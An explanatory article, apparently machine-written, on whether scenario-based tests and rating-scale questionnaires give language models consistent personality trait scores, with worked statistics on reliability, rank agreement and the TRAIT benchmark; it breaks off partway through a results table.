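# Do scenario tests and rating-scale questionnaires give language models the same trait scores?

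## Two ways to score a trait, and what it means for them to agree

A personality trait is a lasting tendency in how someone behaves, such as shyness or determination. Psychologists measure traits with standard tests, and since the early 2020s researchers have given such tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research, uses "trait" to mean a regular pattern in a model's answers, without implying feelings or inner character. In this sense, a model is agreeable if it regularly gives agreeable answers.

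Researchers score these patterns in two ways. In a Likert questionnaire, the model rates statements about itself on a graded scale, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a scenario test, which psychologists call a situational judgment test, the model reads about a situation and picks or recommends a course of action. Both tests give a score for a trait such as extraversion. If the two scores measure different things, a claim that one model is more extraverted than another may hold in only one format. Psychologists use the term convergence, or convergent validity, for agreement between different measures of the same trait.

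Most of this work uses two families of traits. The Big Five are openness (imagination, interest in ideas), conscientiousness (order, self-discipline), extraversion (sociability, assertiveness), agreeableness (trust, altruism) and neuroticism (anxiety, vulnerability to stress). The Dark Triad traits, which are socially harmful, are Machiavellianism (a cynical view of people, strategic manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity, entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness, low empathy). *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) lists these narrower components, called facets, for each of the eight traits. Two common questionnaires are the Big Five Inventory, with 44 statements, and the Short Dark Triad, with 27.

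A model's training may also affect its scores. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of writing. The result is what Ye and colleagues call a base model. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Lee and colleagues call all of this later training "alignment tuning", including learning from example answers and from judgments by people or another AI system about which answers are better. Most models that the public uses have gone through both phases.

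### One trait, two kinds of item

The Big Five Inventory, for example, measures extraversion with eight statements. *Development and validation of the Sensitivity to Intrusiveness Questionnaire* gives one of them as "Like to talk a lot". The respondent rates each statement from 1 to 5.

In a scenario item for the same trait, someone asks about an acquaintance, "How should I approach Giana to rekindle our conversation?" The model chooses one of four approaches to recommend. Striding over with a big smile and a high five counts as high extraversion, as does walking up with a confident greeting and asking about a project Giana loves. Approaching calmly and asking whether she would like company counts as low, as does sitting down quietly and mentioning that she seemed to be alone. The item appears in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) and comes from TRAIT, a test that Lee and colleagues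 built by turning questionnaire statements into thousands of situations.

The two items differ in role as well as layout, since the statement calls for a self-description and the Giana question calls for advice to another person. Scenario tests for people are usually about the test taker's own behavior. The University of Wuppertal's *Situational Judgment Tests* page describes test takers selecting the option closest to what they would most likely do. *Automatic Item Generation for Personality Situational Judgment Tests with Large Language Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces an item of this sort for self-consciousness, a facet of neuroticism. The respondent is giving a presentation when two colleagues start to laugh and whisper. Checking one's clothes or losing the thread scores 1 point, and carrying on or asking the colleagues whether something was unclear scores 0. Some of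 these responses, such as checking one's clothes, are impossible for a language model, which is one reason for test writers to put the model in the role of adviser. But a low correlation between a questionnaire and an advice test may then come from the change of role as much as from the change of format.

Turning ratings into a trait score takes one formula. Some statements run against the trait, such as "I leave things unfinished" in a dependability scale by Olaru, Burrus and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Judgment Tests as a method for measuring personality*, and researchers flip those ratings first, so that on a five-point scale a 2 becomes a 4. They then average all ratings for the trait. Calling that average x, the score on a 0–100 scale is

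score = (x − 1) / 4 × 100.

Subtracting 1 moves the bottom of the scale to zero, and dividing by 4 accounts for the four steps between 1 and 5. An average of 3 gives 50, and an average of 4.2 gives 80.

For a scenario test the score is the share of high-trait choices:

score = high-trait choices / number of scenarios × 100.

A model that makes the extraverted choice in 32 of 40 scenarios also gets 80. But the two 80s have different units. The questionnaire measures how strongly the model endorses a description, and the scenario test measures how often it picks the extraverted option. A model with a mild, steady preference for company could mark 4 ("agree") on every extraversion statement and score 75, then pick the sociable option by a small margin in every scenario and score 100. The scenario score also depends partly on how attractive the test writer made the options.

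Some scenario tests keep a questionnaire's rating scale and change the content of its items, instead of forcing a choice. Olaru and colleagues described a worker who cannot both follow company procedure and deliver a report on time, listed five possible responses, and had people rate the likelihood of each on a five-point scale. They scored the ratings by how far they were from four experts' ratings.

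### Level, rank and response to training

"Do the two tests agree?" can mean several things, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Level agreement means that a model's scenario score and questionnaire score are about the same. Rank agreement means that both formats put a set of models in the same order. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, written r, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (a perfect match). Pearson's version uses the distances between scores, and Spearman's uses only their order. Adding the same number to every score on one test changes neither correlation.

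The following numbers are invented. Five models, A to E, take a questionnaire and two different scenario tests of one trait.

| Invented model | Questionnaire | Scenario test 1 | Scenario test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 72 | 40 |
| B | 78 | 74 | 38 |
| C | 76 | 76 | 36 |
| D | 74 | 78 | 34 |
| E | 72 | 80 | 32 |
| Mean | 76 | 76 | 36 |
| Correlation with questionnaire | | −1 | +1 |

Scenario test 1 has the same average as the questionnaire, and no model's two scores differ by more than 8 points. But the higher a model rates itself on the questionnaire, the fewer high-trait choices it makes in the scenarios, so the order of the models is reversed and the correlation is −1. Scenario test 2 puts the models in the same order as the questionnaire, with a correlation of +1, but every model scores 40 points lower. Test 1 therefore looks like the better match if a researcher reports only averages,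 and test 2 does if they report only correlations.

A milder version of this happens in real data. Schaepers, Freudenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of situation descriptions on the construct-related validity*, gave 158 people a Big Five scenario test in two parallel versions, one with the situations and one with only the question "What would you do?" and the answer options. Scores for gregariousness, self-consciousness and openness to ideas were between a quarter and two fifths of a standard deviation lower when the situations were present, but the average correlation with the same people's self-ratings was nearly the same, at .45 with situations and .46 without.

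Two tests show equal response to training if the tuned model's score minus the base model's score is the same on both. In another invented case, a base model scores 70 on the questionnaire and 30 on the scenario test, and after tuning it scores 80 and 40. The two scores are 40 points apart both before and after tuning, but each rises by 10 points. Suppose instead that the base model scores 60 on both tests, and after tuning it scores 65 on the questionnaire and 90 on the scenario test. The tests agree before tuning and both rank the tuned version higher, but the increase is six times as large on the scenario test.

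The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the scores will be used. Someone choosing the most conscientious of several models needs scores that rank the models correctly. Describing a model as "low in psychopathy" requires scores whose absolute level is meaningful. A developer checking whether tuning changed a trait needs a test that detects the change, and may not care where the scale starts.

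### Why a low correlation can mislead

A correlation of .30 between questionnaire and scenario scores could mean that the two formats measure mostly different things. But a study can conclude this only after ruling out that the tests are noisy, that the models hardly differ on the trait, and that there are too few models to estimate the correlation precisely.

Noise comes first because a simple formula exists for it. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from true differences between respondents, so it runs from 0 to 1. Researchers estimate it from how well a test's items hang together (Cronbach's alpha is the usual figure) or from how closely a repeat of the test reproduces the first result. Random errors on two tests have nothing to do with each other, so they add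 to the spread of the scores and contribute nothing to the relation between them. The observed correlation therefore equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the two reliabilities' product, and dividing undoes the shrinkage:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B).

With reliabilities of .60 and .50, the square root of their product is about .55, so an observed correlation of .30 becomes .30 / .55, or about .55, when corrected for unreliability. That square root is also the highest correlation to expect between two tests with these reliabilities, even if they measure exactly the same trait.

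Li and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write 40 scenario items for five facets. They gave 443 adults these items and the 40 matching statements from the NEO-PI-R, a long-established Big Five questionnaire. The corrected column below contains the results of applying the formula to their correlations and alpha values.

| Facet | Observed r | Scenario reliability | Questionnaire reliability | Corrected r |
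|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consciousness | .68 | .75 | .72 | .93 |
| Gregariousness | .67 | .84 | .88 | .78 |
| Openness to ideas | .48 | .70 | .85 | .62 |
| Self-discipline | .44 | .61 | .89 | .60 |
| Compliance | .36 | .57 | .58 | .63 |

Li and colleagues single out compliance, a facet of agreeableness, as the one with poor convergence. Much of that weakness seems to come from measurement error in both tests, because after correction the correlation for compliance is about the same as those for openness to ideas and self-discipline. The correction depends on the reliability estimates used, however. When 80 of the participants repeated the scenario test two weeks later, their two scores for openness to ideas correlated at only .41. Using .41 instead of .70 as the test's reliability raises the corrected correlation for openness to ideas from .62 to .81. Low retest correlations are common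 for scenario tests. *Development and validation of a HEXACO situational judgment test* (2019), which covers a six-trait relative of the Big Five, reports two-week values between .55 and .74.

Reliability is harder to establish for a language model, because its answers can change with the wording of the prompt or the order of the options, and may differ even when the prompt is the same. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) gives this instability as a reason not to apply human questionnaires to models directly. If a study of models reports a correlation without reliabilities, readers can't tell how much of any shortfall in the correlation is due to noise. Partly random answering can pull scores toward the middle of the scale, but random error does not otherwise shift a whole group of scores in one direction. It is therefore a poor explanation for a 40-point gap between formats when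 one set of scores is far below 50.

Small differences between models lower the correlation between two tests, just as noise does. In an invented example, two tests measure the same trait perfectly except for random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, each test's reliability is 100 / (100 + 9), or .92, and the two tests correlate at about .92. If the models are nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same tests have a reliability of 4 / (4 + 9), or .31, and correlate at about .31. Tuned models may bunch together like this if they all give the answer that looks good, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. The forced-choice format can add to the problem because, as Schaepers and colleagues note, it restricts the variation in scores and may lower correlations with other measures.

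A study can also overstate agreement by pooling base and tuned models. The correlation may be high simply because both tests separate the two groups, even if the tests disagree about every comparison within each group.

Correlations across models are also less precise because studies of models often have fewer than ten, while studies of people have hundreds of respondents. For an observed correlation of .50, the usual 95% confidence interval is about .43 to .57 with 443 respondents, −.25 to .87 with nine models, and −.68 to .96 with five. With five models, a correlation must be at least about .88 to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. These intervals assume independent cases, but models from the same developer, or a base model and its tuned version, are not independent.

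### How well the formats agree in people

In human studies, even good convergence is well short of a correlation of 1. Mussel, Gatzka and Hewig (2018), in *Situational Judgment Tests as an Alternative Measure for Personality Assessment*, wrote a scenario test for five narrow facets. Its correlations with questionnaire scores for the same facets ranged from .41 (compliance) to .70 (openness to ideas). Schaepers and colleagues used shortened versions of that test and found the average of .45 already mentioned. Li and colleagues report an average of .53 across their five facets, and they cite a study by Krumm and colleagues (2024) in which a human-written test of gregariousness reached .69 and a ChatGPT-written one .64. Olaru and colleagues found that their dependability scenarios correlated with self-rated dependability at about .47 and .57 in two samples, and less strongly, at .33 and .44,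 with the broader trait of conscientiousness. Tarigan, Hidayat and Santoso (2026), in *Evaluating Construct Convergence*, tested 289 Indonesian participants and weighted five scenario scores and five questionnaire scores to make the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible. The result was .37, and no individual trait can have done better by the same measure, because any single pair of scores is one of the possible weightings. For a scenario test and a questionnaire aimed at the same narrow facet, then, a correlation of around .5 is ordinary, and about .7 is the highest in these studies.

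One complication in using the human evidence as a yardstick is that it concerns how people rank far more than how high they score. Tarigan and colleagues report average scores between 9 and 12 on the scenario test and between 50 and 82 on the questionnaire, and nobody treats the gap as a disagreement, because the two tests have different raw scales. Comparing levels becomes tempting only when both scores are on a 0–100 scale, as they tend to be in studies of models.

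Scenario answers also partly reflect something besides the trait. Olaru and colleagues split the variation in their dependability items into a part shared by all their measures and a part specific to each format. In their first sample, the scenario items had an average loading (a measure of how closely an item follows a factor) of .21 on shared dependability and .34 on the scenario format, compared with .70 and .19 for the self-rating items on shared dependability and their own format. One explanation, which they take from Lievens and Motowidlo, is that people who choose the dependable response may know that dependable behaviour works well in such situations, whatever they would do themselves. This explanation seems especially likely to apply to scenario tests that ask a model for advice, because giving good advice mostly requires knowing what works.

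## TRAIT and the questionnaires it was built from

TRAIT is well suited to comparing the two formats because its scenarios were developed from questionnaire statements. Two unrelated tests of extraversion may disagree because their writers had different ideas of extraversion. Lee and colleagues reduced that risk by starting from the 71 statements in the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. They then gave six models both the scenarios and the two questionnaires.

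### From 71 statements to 8,000 scenarios

GPT-4 did almost all of the writing. Lee and colleagues trace the extraversion statement "I'm outgoing and sociable" through the process, in wording they shortened for print.

Questionnaire statements tend to be broad. For example, being talkative can mean speaking a lot or being quick to start a conversation. Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 expand the 71 statements into more specific descriptions, and kept 1,600 after filtering, or 200 per trait. One description, based on the statement about being outgoing and sociable, was "I prefer sociable hobbies to quiet, solitary ones."

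Lee and colleagues then needed situations in which such a preference could make a difference. They took these from ATOMIC10×, a commonsense knowledge graph, or database of links between everyday events. One of its 6.45 million entries records that after X and Y argue, X wants to avoid Y. For each description, they drew 20 entries at random. GPT-4 picked the five most relevant and wrote a situation and a question around each, which made 8,000 scenarios, or 1,000 per trait. The entry in the running example is about a person who walks. GPT-4 turned it into a scenario in which a user walks to clear their mind, finds that inviting friends makes the walks social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do.

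GPT-4 then wrote four short recommendations for each scenario, two that fit a person high in the trait and two that fit a person low in it. For the walker, the high-extraversion recommendations are to keep the walks social and to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class, while the low-extraversion ones are to walk alone and to take up a new quiet hobby. Lee and colleagues also had language models paraphrase every item to check whether a change of wording changed the answers. Anyone who agrees to share contact details can download the test, according to *Dataset Card for TRAIT Benchmark* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024).

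The walking scenario differs somewhat from the questionnaire item it was built from. The user wants peace, so even a model that would rate itself as sociable may recommend solo walks because that is the helpful answer. Similar conflicts may be one reason most of the models score lower on extraversion in TRAIT than on the questionnaire.

The link between a scenario and any single statement is also loose, so TRAIT and its source questionnaires share traits but don't consist of matched pairs of items. For the expansion, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 eight sentences typical of high or low levels of a trait and asked for 240 more, which could describe appropriate or inappropriate behaviour. One of the resulting extraversion descriptions is a warning that over-enthusiasm can overshadow realistic or cautious approaches, which is hard to match to any particular statement in the Big Five Inventory.

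### How a choice becomes a score

Lee and colleagues determine a model's answer to a TRAIT scenario from the probability it gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D as its next output, so the model does not have to write an answer. Language models often favour a letter because of its position, so they run each scenario twice, with the high-trait options at A and C and then at B and D. They average each option's two probabilities and take the option with the highest average as the model's choice. The invented example below shows one scenario.

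| Option | High options at A and C | High options at B and D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| High 1 | .40 (A) | .20 (B) | .30 |
| High 2 | .26 (C) | .30 (D) | .28 |
| Low 1 | .26 (B) | .42 (A) | .34 |
| Low 2 | .08 (D) | .08 (C) | .08 |

This model leans towards the letter A in both orders, so a single run would give a high choice in one order and a low choice in the other. After averaging, Low 1 is the most probable option and the scenario counts as low, even though the two high options together have a probability of .58. Because the rule uses only the single most probable option, a model that splits its probability between two high options can be scored as low.

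The trait score is the share of high choices. Lee and colleagues calculate it under three prompts and average the results. The first two prompts ask which suggestion the model would give, and the third contains only the situation, the question and the options. GPT-4's scores hardly depend on the prompt. Its conscientiousness scores, for example, are 93.9, 93.9 and 90.1. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, scores 24.2 and 25.8 on neuroticism under the first two prompts and 59.2 under the third. OLMo-7B-instruct, a small open model, scores 22.2 and 21.3 on psychopathy under the first two and 74.0 under the third.

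The bare prompt raises psychopathy scores for most of the smaller tuned models as well, though usually by 10 to 20 points. This may be because these models give more acceptable answers when the prompt casts them as advisers. But the prompts also differ in layout, and no experiment separates the two possible causes. Either way, GPT-3.5's average neuroticism of about 36 is not close to any of the three scores behind it.

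### Can readers tell which options are high?

Lee and colleagues had two people check a sample of 200 items. Each saw a situation, a question and an option, and judged whether the option fitted a high or a low level of the trait. They were right 97.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lee and colleagues call them psychological professionals, and in the appendix describe them as two graduate students with a background in psychology. They were not native English speakers, so they also saw the items in their first language.

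This result is good evidence that GPT-4 labelled its options sensibly, but it isn't evidence about whether a model that picks the extraverted options would also rate itself as extraverted. Options that are easy to label may even cause the two formats to give different scores. If human readers can easily tell which option is manipulative, a tuned model probably can too, and it may avoid that option for the same reason it avoids other harmful advice.

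Lee and colleagues also trained a classifier on TRAIT's scenarios and options and tested it on statements from IPIP-NEO, a Big Five questionnaire not used to build TRAIT. On the 300-statement version, the classifier correctly judged whether a statement described a high or low level of its trait 92.7% of the time. It named the right trait 63.7% of the time, against 20% for guessing. GPT-4, given no examples, got the level right for 97.7% of the statements and the trait right for 49.7%. Scenario options and questionnaire statements therefore share a good deal of content. However, recognising traits in text is a different task from choosing an answer, which a model has to do on either test.

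### Scenario scores beside questionnaire scores

A single figure in the paper's appendix directly compares TRAIT scores with questionnaire scores. It covers all eight traits for six models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. All are tuned except Mistral-7B, which is a base model. Lee and colleagues rescaled the questionnaire averages to 0–100.

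The figure labels every questionnaire score "BFI", including those for the Dark Triad, which the Big Five Inventory does not measure. The Dark Triad scores almost certainly come from the Short Dark Triad, since they are consistent with a test that has nine statements per trait, each rated on a five-point scale, and is given under three prompts. Each cell below shows the TRAIT score and then the questionnaire score, both rounded.

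| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Psychopathy | Machiavellianism | Narcissism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58 / 73 | 93 / 72 | 35 / 54 | 86 / 82 | 24 / 30 | 0 / 8 | 11 / 21 | 8 / 55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64 / 68 | 93 / 61 | 39 / 57 | 73 / 57 | 36 / 47 | 10 / 51 | 21 / 66 | 16 / 56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58 / 54 | 89 / 59 | 34 / 51 | 77 / 65 | 36 / 45 | 10 / 26 | 18 / 18 | 11 / 33 |
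| Llama-2-7B-chat | 76 / 70 | 80 / 54 | 58 / 58 | 74 / 54 | 26 / 58 | 23 / 70 | 26 / 83 | 22 / 61 |
| Mistral-7B | 72 / 74 | 86 / 54 | 43 / 69 | 74 / 65 | 18 / 49 | 12 / 63 | 24 / 67 | 19 / 70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 50 / 70 | 88 / 65 | 32 / 56 | 73 / 69 | 35 / 48 | 7 / 33 | 16 / 44 | 13 / 59 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that, for various traits and models, the levels of the self-assessment scores match neither each other nor the TRAIT scores. They don't report correlations between TRAIT and questionnaire scores, so they leave rank agreement open. The next table gives rank agreement for the six models, calculated from the scores printed in the paper.

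| Trait | Mean TRAIT score | Mean questionnaire score | Difference | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 63.2 | 68.3 | −5.1 | .35 | .28 |
| Conscientiousness | 87.9 | 60.8 | +27.1 | .81 | .75 |
| Extraversion | 40.1 | 57.6 | −17.5 | .77 | .39 |
| Agreeableness | 75.9 | 65.3 | +10.6 | .52 | .84 |
| Neuroticism | 29.1 | 46.2 | −17.1 | −.31 | .03 |
| Psychopathy | 10.5 | 42.0 | −31.5 | .83 | .87 |
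| Machiavellianism | 19.3 | 49.8 | −30.6 | .83 | .86 |
| Narcissism | 14.5 | 55.9 | −41.4 | .83 | .57 |

Scores on TRAIT and the questionnaire differ most for the Dark Triad. Every model scores higher on the questionnaire than on TRAIT for psychopathy and narcissism, and every model except Llama-3-8B-Instruct does so for Machiavellianism. The rank correlations between the two tests are also highest for these traits. Llama-2-7B-chat has the highest TRAIT score on all three and the highest questionnaire score on two of them. For openness, the average scores are only five points apart, but the models rank in largely different orders on the two tests.

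TRAIT and the questionnaire rank some models very differently on neuroticism. Llama-2-7B-chat scores highest on the questionnaire and third lowest on TRAIT. Mistral-7B scores second highest on the questionnaire and lowest on TRAIT.

With six models, a Spearman correlation would have to reach about .89 to be significant at the 5% level, and none does. The Pearson correlation for agreeableness is .84, but it drops to about .23 without GPT-4, which scores far above the other models on both tests. The same few models score high or low on all three Dark Triad traits, so the three matching correlations of .83 are not independent evidence.

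The choice of run can even change the sign of a correlation. The figure gives Llama-2-7B-chat a TRAIT neuroticism score of 26.0, but a table elsewhere in the appendix gives it 38.9. According to the figure's caption, the Llama 2 models ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that normally come before a conversation), which may explain the difference. Using the table's score changes the Spearman correlation for neuroticism from −.31 to +.20.

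The figure also includes a third test, Anthropic-Eval, in which the model answers yes or no to statements about itself that a language model wrote. Like the questionnaires, it is a self-report test, so if self-report were the main cause of the disagreement, its scores should be closer to the questionnaire scores than to the TRAIT scores. On the Big Five they are slightly closer, differing on average by 14 points from the questionnaire scores and 19 from the TRAIT scores. On the Dark Triad they are closer to TRAIT, differing by 12 points from its scores and 24 from the questionnaire scores. For example, GPT-4's narcissism score is 54.6 on the Short Dark Triad, 5.8 on the yes/no statements and 7.5 on the TRAIT scenarios.

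For the Dark Triad at least, much of the gap seems to come from something other than the difference between describing oneself and giving advice. The yes/no and TRAIT scores are both percentages of one kind of answer, while the questionnaire score is an average rating. The two self-report tests also use different statements.

Some questionnaire scores look odd in themselves. Llama-2-7B-chat scores above 50 on all eight traits, including both agreeableness (54) and Machiavellianism (83). A model could produce this pattern if it tended to agree with statements whatever their content, or to favour the answer at a particular end of the list.

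### Refusals and steadiness

Lee and colleagues gave TRAIT and four self-report tests to eight models. They argue that TRAIT is the better test, mainly because the models refused it less often and answered it more consistently. The sensitivity columns below show the percentage of items on which a model's answer changed when the researchers changed the prompt, reversed the order of the options or paraphrased the item. Lower is better in every column.

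| Test | Traits | Refused, free answer | Refused, multiple choice | Changed with prompt | Changed with option order | Changed with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five Inventory | Big Five | 53.9 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 62.0 | 22.9 |
| IPIP-NEO | Big Five | 49.5 | 28.1 | 44.5 | 62.3 | 24.5 |
| Anthropic-Eval | Big Five | 41.7 | 17.4 | 27.2 | 36.7 | 27.1 |
| TRAIT | Big Five | 3.1 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 33.5 | 24.5 |
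| Short Dark Triad | Dark Triad | 45.7 | 27.7 | 54.7 | 66.5 | 27.3 |
| Anthropic-Eval | Dark Triad | 40.6 | 14.8 | 33.9 | 40.2 | 32.4 |
| TRAIT | Dark Triad | 3.3 | 0.0 | 28.1 | 28.2 | 16.8 |

When models answered in their own words, they refused more than half of the Big Five Inventory but about 3% of TRAIT. The typical reason given was that an AI has no personal experiences or preferences, an objection that doesn't arise when a user wants advice about a walk. Refusal rates varied widely between models in the results from Lee and colleagues. GPT-3.5 refused none of the Big Five Inventory under any prompt, while Tulu2-7B-DPO, a tuned version of Llama 2, refused at least 95% of it under all three prompts.

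Refusals also affect what the questionnaire scores mean. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 89%, 91% and 30% of the Big Five Inventory under the three prompts, yet its scores are exactly the values that a complete set of ratings would give. The most likely explanation is that Lee and colleagues took the most probable rating for each statement, as they did with TRAIT's options. If so, the model's agreeableness score of 65 is partly based on ratings that it would not have given in an ordinary reply.

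The other large difference is in sensitivity to option order, which is 62.0% for the Big Five Inventory and 33.5% for TRAIT. Part of this difference may come from the number of possible answers. A model answering at random would change its answer four times out of five when choosing among five ratings, and half the time when choosing between high and low. Lee and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting a change only when the level of the answer changed, but they don't define "level" for a five-point rating. The yes/no test, which has two possible answers and no scenarios, has a sensitivity of 36.7%, close to TRAIT's. For the Big Five traits, the yes/no test is less sensitive than TRAIT to changes of prompt, and the Big Five Inventory is slightly less sensitive than either to paraphrases.

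Low scores can also make a test look consistent. Suppose a model picks the high option in a random 16% of scenarios, about the average Dark Triad score of these eight models. If it answered at random again at the same rate, its choice would change in about 27% of scenarios (2 × .16 × .84). TRAIT's sensitivity to option order on the Dark Triad is 28.2%, no better than random answering. Its sensitivity to paraphrasing is 16.8%, which is clearly better than chance.

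A test can be consistent without being accurate. If every model always picked the kind option, the test would be perfectly consistent but could not distinguish one model from another. GPT-4's psychopathy score on TRAIT is steady, at 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 under the three prompts, but this doesn't show whether a score near 0 or the questionnaire's 8 describes GPT-4 better, or whether either predicts what it does in a long conversation. To find out, a researcher would need to compare both tests' predictions with a further measure of behaviour. Lee and colleagues list open-ended and multi-turn settings as future work.

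The steadiness results do give a reason to distrust the questionnaire scores in the comparison. If reversing the answer scale changes most of a model's ratings, its questionnaire score partly reflects the order of the options. This error is systematic, because a model that tends to pick the first option will agree with nearly everything if the scale starts with "very accurate", and its scores on several traits can shift together. The correction formula can't use the sensitivity percentages because they aren't reliabilities. The percentages also come mostly from models outside the direct comparison, which shares only GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with the steadiness results.

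### Five scenarios from one description

Each of TRAIT's 1,600 descriptions has five scenarios, so researchers can check whether a model makes the same choice in all five. Lee and colleagues counted how often eight models did so (all high or all low), how often one choice differed from the other four, and how often the choices split three to two.

| Trait as printed | Five the same (%) | Four to one (%) | Three to two (%) |
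|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 11.7 | 36.4 | 51.9 |
| Conscientiousness | 46.4 | 34.7 | 19.0 |
| Extraversion | 13.9 | 32.9 | 53.1 |
| Neuroticism | 19.4 | 35.5 | 45.1 |
| Openness | 24.9 | 37.7 | 37.4 |
| Psychopathy | 28.1 | 37.6 | 34.3 |
| Machiavellianism | 42.6 | 30.3 | 27.1 |
| Narcissism | 61.2 | 22.2 | 16.6 |

For agreeableness and extraversion, more than half of the descriptions split two to three. Narcissism has the fewest such splits, at 16.6%, but some of the trait names may be in the wrong order. Most models score so low on psychopathy under either of the prompts that ask for a suggestion that well over half of the psychopathy descriptions must have drawn five low choices, but the table gives 28.1%. Psychopathy may therefore be the trait with the fewest splits. Whichever names are correct, splits are frequent on some traits and few on others.

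GPT-4 chooses the high-extraversion option in one of the five scenarios from the over-enthusiasm description, where it recommends going to a popular dating event. It takes the low option in the other four. It suggests staying home to finish a project instead of going to an exclusive show the night before the deadline, though this scenario tests conscientiousness at least as much as extraversion. It also favors approaching community leaders privately over launching a petition with a lively event, sending an informative email over holding an office recycling competition, and asking other people about their experiences over talking about one's own achievements. The answers seem to split because GPT-4 recommends what would work in each situation.

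The agreeableness row is close to what unrelated scenarios would produce. If a model made the high choice in 65% of scenarios, regardless of which description they came from, its five choices would be identical for 12% of descriptions, split four to one for 36% and split three to two for 52%. This comparison is rough because it treats all eight models alike. Still, for agreeableness, knowing that scenarios share a description seems to help little in predicting a model's choices once its overall score is known.

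This matters when comparing a model's rating of one statement with its choice in one scenario written from it. If the model's answers across the five situations split three to two, the answer in a single scenario is high or low depending on which situation the researcher happened to write. Conscientiousness is less affected, because nearly half of its descriptions get the same answer in all five situations. For the other Big Five traits, a fair comparison has to average over many situations for each statement. TRAIT averages over whole traits, with 1,000 scenarios for each. Random variation in the situations GPT-4 wrote therefore moves a trait score by at most about three points either way (at 95% confidence, if the scenarios are independent), which is too little to explain the gaps of 17 points or more on six of the eight traits.

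## Three studies that set questionnaire answers beside answers to situations

TRAIT's direct comparison covers six models and only situations in which a user asks for advice. Three other studies gave models both questionnaires and situations. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, compared trait scores across nine models. (They are a different group from Li, Zhang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write scenario items for people.) Ai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not*, compared a model's rating of each statement with its answer to a situation written to match that statement. These two studies are among the earliest paired tests of language models. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, later compared the ranking of a model's traits on a questionnaire with the ranking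 implied by its likely replies to real users.

### How each study paired its tests

Li, Huang and colleagues had the models rate the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory from 1 to 5. They also gave the models five vignettes, one for each trait, each a short description of a situation followed by an open question. In the agreeableness vignette, a housemate has painted the respondent's room because she had paint left over, and the respondent has to say how they would feel and what they would do. Two language models, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama3-70B, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply fit a description of the trait, and the average of their ratings was the vignette score. No vignette corresponds to a particular statement in the questionnaire.

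Ai and colleagues matched the two kinds of test much more closely. They took 180 statements from three questionnaires. Two are based on the Big Five, and the third, 16 Personalities, comes from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types. (Li, Huang and colleagues left the Myers-Briggs out of their own tests because of its limited scientific use and disputed validity.) Sixteen people, one of each type, wrote a situation from their own lives for every statement, with two opposite actions. The researchers condensed these into one situation per statement. Ten reviewers then checked whether each situation fitted its statement, and every pair received more than 90% approval.

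For the statement "You are the life of the party", the situation is a social gathering where action A is to blend in and have low-key conversations, and action B is to start games and entertain people. The model rates the statement from 1 (does not apply) to 7 (applies completely), and the situation from 1 (action A applies completely) to 7 (action B applies completely). In all eight examples printed in the paper, action B fits the statement, so a consistent respondent gives about the same rating to both. Some of the situations add very little to the statement. For "You waste your time", the situation is "In everyday life", and the choice is between always using time productively and always spending it on meaningless activities.

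Song and colleagues took their situations from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, none of them written for a personality test. Each query has five ready-written replies. The dataset's makers asked 681 people how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and gave them short questionnaires on personality and values. A reply counts towards a trait if people's scores on that trait correlated at .30 or higher with how similar they found the reply to their own thinking. The researchers calculate how likely each tested model would be to write each reply, without showing it the replies in the prompt or asking it to choose among them.

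| Study | What links the two tests | The model's answer to a situation | How the answer becomes a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Huang and colleagues | The trait | A reply in its own words | Two language models rate the reply |
| Ai and colleagues | A single statement | A rating between two actions | The rating is the score |
| Song and colleagues | The trait or value | The probability of five ready-written replies | People's earlier ratings decide which replies count towards which trait |

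In all three studies, respondents give their own reactions to the situations, whereas in TRAIT they advise someone else. A gap between formats in these studies therefore can't come from switching between describing oneself and advising a user.

### Trait scores for nine models

Li, Huang and colleagues tested two models from OpenAI, two from Meta, three from Mistral AI, GLM4 and Qwen-turbo. Each cell below shows the questionnaire score followed by the vignette score, both on a scale of 1 to 5.

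| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.20 / 4.5 | 3.22 / 5.0 | 3.00 / 4.0 | 3.22 / 4.0 | 2.88 / 2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 3.40 / 5.0 | 4.56 / 5.0 | 3.50 / 4.5 | 4.56 / 4.0 | 2.50 / 1.5 |
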